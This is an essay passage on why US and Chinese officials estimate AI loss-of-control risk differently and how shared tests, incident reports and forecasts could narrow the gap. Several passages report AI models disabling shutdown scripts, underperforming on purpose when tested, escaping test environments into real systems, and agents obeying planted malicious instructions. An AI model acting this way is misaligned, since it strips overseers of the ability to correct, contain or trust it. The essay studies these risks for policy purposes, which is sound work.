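Trump's remarks do not fit any single estimate of AI's danger. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that he rejected calls to slow down, wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and described his leadership and regulatory authority as enough protection. Two months later he said that superintelligence "may be too super."

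His administration's actions are better evidence that it takes some danger seriously. The German Marshall Fund describes a review of new models before release that is nominally voluntary but forceful in practice. A government that saw no danger would have little reason to burden its own companies with such a review. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the review was aimed at cyberattacks or at loss of control.

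In 2025 the main American government testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted. This result is public, but it measures only how easily criminals could hijack a model. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates, which gave Chinese officials a reason to discount them.

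American intelligence agencies have likewise publicly described AI mostly as a contest. In their 2025 threat assessment, they judged that China almost certainly has a strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They have not published an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI.

In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of loss of control, defined broadly enough to include a system acting beyond the scope its operators intended. Had it passed, the government would have had to produce something close to the missing estimate of catastrophic risk. Ten months earlier, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to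 build artificial general intelligence first.

### Borrowed numbers and borrowed evidence

The probabilities of catastrophe that appear in Chinese state media come from abroad. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on Qiushi's website, cites both Hinton's 10–20% estimate and LeCun's doubts. In The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), the policy expert Nicolas Miailhe discusses a 20% risk, which he attributes to Hinton, Bengio and others. American newspapers print the same figures, so an American who read them in a Chinese newspaper would learn nothing new about the danger.

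Hinton's number also changed meaning as it was repeated. Axios gave it as the probability of human extinction, whereas Zhong Yan gives it as the probability that AI gets completely out of control.

Much of the framework's evidence is borrowed too. Its box on unexpected behaviour, based on industry reports, describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, models that did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches a July 2026 incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which two of its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in search of the answers. As with the smoke estimates for nuclear winter, Chinese officials who became more worried after reading about this incident were responding to the same fact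 as their American counterparts.

The governments do not have equal access to each other's systems. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so foreigners can download and test them. In August the British AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of its test environment. The leading American models are closed, and according to the framework, outsiders can hardly audit the safety rules of closed models. American officials who review models before release may therefore have seen things that no Chinese official has. Chinese regulators may know of failures that Chinese companies have not published.

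### Disagreement inside each country

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed with him, but Trump did not. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. That accusation is about motive, and the danger could be as great as Amodei thinks even if his rules would help Anthropic.

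There is a similar dispute in China. People's Daily printed Zeng Yi's preference for a slower pace, while its sister paper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want everyone to slow down and still distrust a rival who proposes it.

Chinese companies are bolder about self-improvement than the framework's drafters. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement a very plain idea. The jacquesthibs post suggests that these companies expect AI to match human abilities but have not absorbed the possibility that it might far exceed them. This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, the companies and the drafters have very different expectations of the same technology. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin,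 has stressed another danger. He warned in September that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure, a danger that comes from a foreign attacker using an obedient model.

Nationality predicted every scientist's position on the seismic data at the 1959 Geneva meetings, but it predicts much less about positions on AI. For example, Amodei's view on the pace of AI development is closer to Zeng Yi's than to the White House's.

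The terms "the American prior" and "the Chinese prior" are therefore misleading. A prior belongs to someone who combines all their evidence by Bayes' rule, and a government does not do this even if all its agencies do. Suppose the priors of 30% and 1% from the earlier example belong to two agencies of one government, whose official figure is their average, 15.5%. One shared alarm moves the agencies to 63% and 3.9%, as before, so the average rises to 33.5%. A single person starting at 15.5% would have moved to 42%. A rival that treated the government as one person would infer that it gave the alarm a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, although both agencies gave it 4.

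Voting causes a different problem, because majority judgments can be inconsistent even when no agency has reasoned badly. Suppose three agencies consider whether AI will soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and whether it will be hard to control. The first answers yes to both questions, the second only to the question about power, and the third only to the question about control. Each question gets a yes from two agencies, but only one agency answers yes to both. A government that published the majority view on every point would therefore say that AI will be powerful enough and that it will be hard to control, but deny that it will be both.

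Governments also change their positions without any new evidence, as the American government did when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Aumann's theorem could apply to two officials who know each other's estimates. Applying it to two governments requires a rule for combining many opinions into one, and neither government has published such a rule for AI.

### What the two governments have told each other

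American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, and their accounts of these meetings differ.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions and pressure |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
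| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails"; humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI | A short record with little detail |

Every entry is a general statement or an arrangement for further talks. Neither side appears to have published any estimate, test result or incident data that it received from the other at these meetings.

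The Geneva talks ended without a joint statement. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to try again but announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

At an Asia Society event in San Francisco, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, said that Americans learn from dialogue where China is going with AI, what has failed there, and which weaknesses they might exploit. Chinese officials can read her remarks too, which gives them a good reason to share little.

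American officials proposed the incident channel when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before the September summit. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the new dialogue was due to meet by November.

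The channel is the first arrangement through which the two countries could share data about particular events. But Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, so each side can decide what to report and the other cannot check it. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that the two countries are not ready for AI arms control, because they perceive the risks differently and lack the data.

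The United States and China have not quite settled what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account of the summit kept the older term. The difference may be only in the label, but it would matter if one side came to think that the incident channel covered every AI system while the other thought it covered only systems more capable than people.

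The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of joint guardrails, and Bessent said the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement could prevent an accident, but both leaders could accept it without agreeing on how likely AI is to escape control.

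Unofficial talks have lasted longer. R. David Edelman, who is featured in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has taken part in one such dialogue for seven years. *From Geneva* also mentions shared concerns about cyberattacks and biological risks. Researchers at Tsinghua University held two more dialogues in Munich in February 2026, one of them with Brookings. The report that followed, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), examines how terrorists and criminals might misuse AI and includes a chapter on differences in how people perceive that risk.

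Loss of control has come up in unofficial exchanges too. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others signed a statement in Beijing saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao counts losing control of AI agents among the risks the two countries share. Academics can say such things more freely than diplomats, but they usually have no access to their governments' secret tests.

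### A shared assessment without a shared number

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a joint assessment. It grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, intended or not. Independent experts wrote the report, and Bengio chaired it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

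The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, summarised the evidence on loss of control but did not give a probability. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. American and Chinese officials could accept this description without revealing, or even forming, an estimate of their own.

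The second edition appeared in February 2026. China was among its backers, but *Time* reported that the United States, unlike the year before, declined to support it. A month earlier Trump had ordered the country out of dozens of international organisations, so the refusal may have had more to do with his administration's attitude to international bodies than with any change in how dangerous American officials thought AI was.

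China's support also does not show how much, if at all, its government shares the experts' concerns. The report is more useful than the summit statements because it collects test results and incidents from companies and researchers in many countries. But nearly all of that material was already public, and neither government has to contribute what it knows privately.

### Which account fits the differences

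The July break-in is the best test of the four accounts, because people in both countries accepted the same facts. Zhong Yan took it as proof that American policy neglects safety. Trump, after a summer of such incidents, still thought his own authority was enough protection, while the heads of two leading American AI companies wanted to slow down. Their different reactions favour the account in which people interpret the same evidence differently. But they disagreed mostly about who was to blame and what to do, and two people could disagree about those things even if both gave loss of control a 5% chance.

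Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in definition. In guidelines for AI agents issued in May 2026, Chinese regulators used "operational loss of control" to mean a security risk that developers should detect and block, which is very different from the threat to human survival described in Qiushi. According to Lonergan, China's leaders also judge AI by whether it threatens the party's rule, a danger that no American estimate would include.

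Both sides could plausibly be misstating the danger for strategic reasons, but the simplest motive, exaggerating the danger to slow down a rival, does not fit China well. A government with that motive would be expected to ask for a slowdown. Qing Yuan's essay contains no such request, and Global Times attacked the American who made one. The warnings may serve other purposes, since the same essay criticises export controls and promotes a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. An American administration that wants to win a race has a reason to play down the danger. Confidential assessments would help to settle the matter, but neither government has released any. Qiushi is a partial substitute because it is written for party officials in China, though its editors know that foreigners read it.

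There is too little public evidence to test the other two accounts, differing priors and self-deception. Showing that priors differ would require estimates that each side recorded before it saw the same evidence, and no such estimates are public. The wide disagreement within each country suggests that nationality does not determine anyone's prior, but the people who speak in public may not be typical of the officials who make decisions. Self-deception is just as hard to detect from public statements. The officials responsible for AI safety in Washington and Beijing might even give nearly the same probability if asked the same question in private.

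## What kind of exchange could narrow estimates of AI danger

American and Chinese officials could start exchanging information about AI danger without knowing why their estimates differ, or even whether they do. But an exchange that removes one cause of disagreement may leave others in place.

| Cause of the gap | Exchange that could narrow it |
|---|---|
| Each side has private information | Sharing test results and incident reports |
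| One side misstates what it knows | Evidence that the other side can check |
| They read the same evidence differently | Agreeing before a test what each result would mean |
| They define the danger differently | Common wording |
| They started from different priors | A long run of evidence that both sides see |

Agreeing on common wording should come first, because it takes little effort and the other exchanges depend on it. People have to agree on rules for interpreting a result before they see it, since a government that already knows the result can pick the rule that suits it. Different priors will take longest to overcome, and people can reasonably blame them for a disagreement only after ruling out the other causes.

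### Testing the same model

Two governments can test the same model to find out whether they measure danger the same way. American and Chinese institutes do not appear to have published such a test, but several friendly governments have.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot from October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The institutes used well-known tests that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about its safety.

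| Institute | School maths, first score | School maths, after comparing code | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes then shared their code and the model's full answers. They found that their programs picked out the final answer in different ways and set different limits on how long the model could reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

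If the institutes had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 90%, Singapore would have cleared the model based on its first result, and the other two would have restricted it. The institutes trusted each other enough to look for a bug, and their experts were already meeting every week. Rival governments might have suspected each other of cheating instead.

On the reading test, the problem was that the two teams prompted the model differently. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The American team had the model reason first and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British team gave it basic instructions and no examples. The American score was more than nine points higher. Neither team had made a mistake, but only the American score reflected what the model could do with careful prompting. To account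 for such differences, the institutes reported a range of scores across prompting methods. They also suggested registering experiments in advance and agreeing how to report negative results.

### Tests of AI agents

Agents, which use tools and take many steps, are harder to test than models that only answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise by nine members of the same network. The United States was not among them, although the exercise used American test code.

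In the part on cybersecurity, British, European and Australian testers gave two open models puzzles in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The teams first ran the same standard set-up, then each changed different settings. The choice of test affected the results most. With the standard instructions, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on one set of puzzles, Intercode, and 10.5% on a harder set, Cybench. Two governments that each used only one of these sets might therefore disagree about whether the model was nearly harmless or alarming.

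Chance also affected the results. Each model tried every puzzle ten times, and on about half of the 79 Intercode puzzles it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two governments that each ran the test once could therefore get different results using identical methods. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Some failures came from faults in the test setup. Both models failed one puzzle all ten times, and the testers found that the agent could not download a file it needed, although they could open it in an ordinary browser. In another puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. Faults like these make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

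The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The testers had to decide what counted as safe, such as whether sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name is a leak. Such decisions determine whether an agent passes, so Seah and colleagues advise testers to make them early. According to AISI, the best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversations. The comparison is rough because the models and topics also differed, but it suggests that two governments could disagree about a model's safety because one tested its responses in conversation and the other tested its actions as an agent.

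### What China and the United States could test

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has ten members, including the United States but not China, which is unlikely to join soon. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation.

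China could still use the network's methods, which are public. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to define what they are measuring before they start and to score every model's answers by the same rules. Testers may tailor instructions to each model to find out the most it can do, but they should record every change and its effect.

The guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. These areas matter most for loss of control, so two governments could follow the guidance exactly and still disagree about what their results mean. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises one remedy, advised by the French institute. Before testing, evaluators should ask what decision the test will inform and which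 results would change that decision.

The United States and China could start by testing a model that both can download, such as Kimi K3. The two governments would agree on the tasks, the scoring and the number of attempts. Each would write down what it would conclude from a high or a low score, then run the test in its own laboratory. They would exchange results at the same moment, so that neither could adjust its figures to match or contradict the other's. If the scores differed, their teams could compare code, as the institutes did in 2024.

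Such a test would reveal little about the most dangerous systems, because the leading American models are closed. But it would show whether the two countries' methods produce the same result, much as the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 did for underground explosions. Each government could then run the same test on its own closed models and report a score that the other would understand, even if it could not check the score.

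The current US-China talks may take a small step in this direction. Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would not by itself transfer private information about particular models.

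*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier that year. Two rival governments will probably find such an agreement harder to reach than two American companies under the same laws did.

### Sharing reports of incidents

An incident report can contain information that no planned test would produce, because it describes something a system did unexpectedly. The new alert channel between the United States and China could provide such reports. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

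A government can learn more from the channel, including from periods without reports, if its rival reports incidents reliably. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China has a serious incident in a given three-month period. If China would report nine in ten such incidents, three months without a report lower the American estimate of the chance that one occurred from 10% to 1.1%. If China would report only one in ten, the estimate falls only to 9.1%. Counts of reports are also hard to compare, because a country that has 10 incidents and reports 6 will look worse than one that has 20 and reports 2.

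The two governments therefore need a common definition of an incident. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that rivals could develop one together, and add that a standard would have to specify how serious an incident must be before a country must report it, what the report should contain and who receives it. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss the failures that companies and governments keep to themselves.

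Officials could test a draft definition on public incidents, such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face or Kimi K3's escape from its test environment. Each side would say separately whether the incident counted, how serious it was, and how much it changed their estimate of the danger. This would expose differences in wording and interpretation without revealing secrets.

A bare alert may be enough to prevent a crisis, which is the channel's main purpose. Lonergan compares the channel to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and lowered the risk of accidental escalation. But a report would need more detail to change an estimate of long-term danger, including what users had asked the system to do, what permissions it had, whether it tried to hide its actions, and how the users stopped it.

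### Forecasts with reasons

The two governments could also nominate analysts to forecast the same near-term events, using the method of the 2023 forecasting study and giving reasons for each estimate. For example, they could forecast whether testers will find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This was the study's best shared crux, with the deadline moved here to the end of 2028. The three analysts in this table are invented.

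| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| Analyst 2 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Analyst 3 | 40% | 2% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The last column is the average of the two possible risks, weighted by the chance of each finding. Analysts 1 and 2 disagree only about what the testers will find, so they will agree once the result is known. Analysts 1 and 3 expect the same finding, but their risk estimates will differ by a factor of about ten whatever the result. More forecasts about what models can do would not narrow that gap, so they should discuss why the same finding worries one of them so much more.

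Judging by the 2023 study, one such question is unlikely to close a large gap, but asking it is useful because it shows where the gap comes from. Forecasters' reasons matter because two people can react in opposite ways to the same event, as forecasters did to the prospect of rapid economic growth.

The question's wording also matters. "Avoid shutdown" could mean that a model rents computers from several companies, so that one copy survives when another stops, or that it breaks into secure private computing centres, which is much harder. Two analysts who read the phrase differently could give very different probabilities without disagreeing about either case, so it would be better to ask about each separately.

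Scoring the forecasts would discourage exaggeration, at least in the first column. A common method penalizes each forecast by the square of the gap between it and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and the smallest total penalty wins. An analyst who believes the chance is 40% and says so expects a penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If they say 70% instead, the expected penalty rises to 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33. But nobody can score the estimates of catastrophe, so an analyst who wanted to alarm the other side could still inflate those.

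New questions every year would also give analysts with different priors a growing body of shared evidence. This would narrow the gap between their estimates only if they had said beforehand how each answer would change those estimates, and kept to it.

### What sharing could give away

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks for a country that cooperates with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

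Methods for testing a model can be valuable. Telling a language model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers later built it into their systems. The American team's instructions in the 2024 reading test also raised the score. A test of how well a model can attack computer networks may also reveal what the testers know about weaknesses in their own networks. It also gives anyone trying to build a better attacker a goal to work toward.

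These risks vary greatly between kinds of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols, such as incident standards, than on joint evaluations, because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. They think the same of verification, meaning methods for checking a claim someone has already made. An inspector who asks what data a company used to train its model may discover secrets, but would learn much less by only checking whether the company used a particular dataset the inspector already has.

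Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A comparable AI test might run in a sealed computing environment and release only the number of failures. Governments could also restrict joint tests to less sensitive topics, such as whether a model gives false information, though these would reveal less about catastrophic risk. No design entirely avoids this tradeoff, because the most useful evidence about danger will often be the most sensitive.

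The checking tools would also need checking, because a government that helped to write them might leave itself a secret way to pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. They also warn that mathematical proofs of safety, which work for some ordinary software, were still far from adequate for language models in 2025.

### What a rival might choose to show

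A government could keep every promise to share results and still mislead its rival by choosing which results to share. In the earlier alarm example, the test misses 20% of dangerous systems, and one result without an alarm lowers an estimate from 10% to 2.7%. Now suppose Government A runs the test five times and shows Government B one result without an alarm if it gets any. A dangerous system will produce at least one such result 67% of the time, and a safe system almost always will. B should then lower its estimate only to about 7%, even though the result it sees is genuine.

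Registering the tests beforehand would solve much of this problem. A would tell B how many times it planned to run the test, and B would expect that many results. B could also choose at random which full records to inspect. Neither safeguard would stop A from running secret trials first, or from submitting a safer version of the model than the one it uses.

Honest governments also withhold information. The Canadian institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for as much openness as possible but would keep back material such as data on biological weapons and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. A rival can't easily tell this secrecy from a cover-up. Each government could help by listing the tests it has run, including those whose contents or results it is keeping secret, so that the other side at least knows how much is missing.

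### Agreement for the wrong reasons

If the American and Chinese governments both used the Cybench or Intercode puzzles, any faults in the puzzles would affect both sets of results. Their scores might match closely and both be too low. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes looked for a bug because their results disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty program, they would have had no reason to look.

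Shared tests also provide weaker evidence than they seem to, as the borrowed climate model did for nuclear winter. If the second alarm in the earlier example came from the same flawed test on the same system, both estimates should stay close to 31% rather than rise to 64%. Governments that counted it as a new finding would agree with each other but overestimate the danger.

The governments could reduce this problem by testing in two stages. In the first, both would run the same test to check whether their laboratories get the same result. In the second, each would design its own test of the same danger without seeing the other's. Matching results in the second stage would be better evidence about the system, though both teams may still rely on the same papers and overlook the same thing.

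### Acting together without agreeing

Governments do not need equal estimates to cooperate. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 200, and the precaution would certainly prevent it. A government that puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects to save 200p by acting. Acting is worthwhile if

200p > 1, or p > 0.5%.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected loss without the precaution | Act at a cost of 1? |
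|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.24 | No |
| 1% | 2 | Yes |
| 20% | 40 | Yes |

Two governments that put the risk at 1% and 20% would both pay 1 unit for a precaution, and would disagree only about precautions that cost between 2 and 40 units. A government that put the risk at 0.12%, the median skeptic's final estimate in the 2023 forecasting study, would pay 0.2 units but not 1. Negotiators could therefore begin with cheap precautions and leave the expensive ones until they had more evidence.

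One of those skeptics said that people on their side also considered 1% a high risk, and some found their own estimates worryingly high. Their median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 1%. If that outcome were also a loss of 200 units, even they would find it worth giving up 1 unit for a precaution that prevented it. So whether two sides can agree to act may depend on which harms the precaution covers.

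This kind of cooperation has a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both countries saw the benefit of avoiding an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The two governments did not have to agree first on how likely an accident was.

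The threshold changes if any of the assumptions change. A precaution that prevents only half of catastrophes prevents half as much harm, so the threshold doubles to 1%. A government with different values, which thinks a catastrophe would be only 50 times as bad as the precaution, needs a probability above 2% to act. It could agree with its rival that the risk is 1% and still refuse to act, and no exchange of evidence about the risk would change that.

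Fear of the other side can also block agreement. Suppose the precaution works only if both governments adopt it, and a government that acts alone loses 5 more units by falling behind in the race. If it thinks there is a probability q that its rival will join in, acting is worthwhile when

200pq > 1 + 5(1 − q).

q must be above about 86% if the risk is 1%, and above about 13% if the risk is 20%. A government that puts the risk at 1% would gladly act if it were sure its rival would cooperate, but it will not act on an even chance of cooperation. It may be especially doubtful if it believes, perhaps wrongly, that its rival puts the risk near zero.

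In this situation, each government mainly needs a yes or no answer on whether the other's estimate is above the threshold. But a government that wanted only its rival to slow down would also say yes, so the rival can't rely on the answer until someone can check what the government does. Bucknall and colleagues discuss ways to check how much computing power a country uses, including equipment built into chips and spot checks of chip shipments. The built-in equipment was at an early stage in 2025 and would have to resist tampering. If such checks worked, each government could become confident that the other was keeping its side of a deal, even if their estimates of the danger remained far apart.
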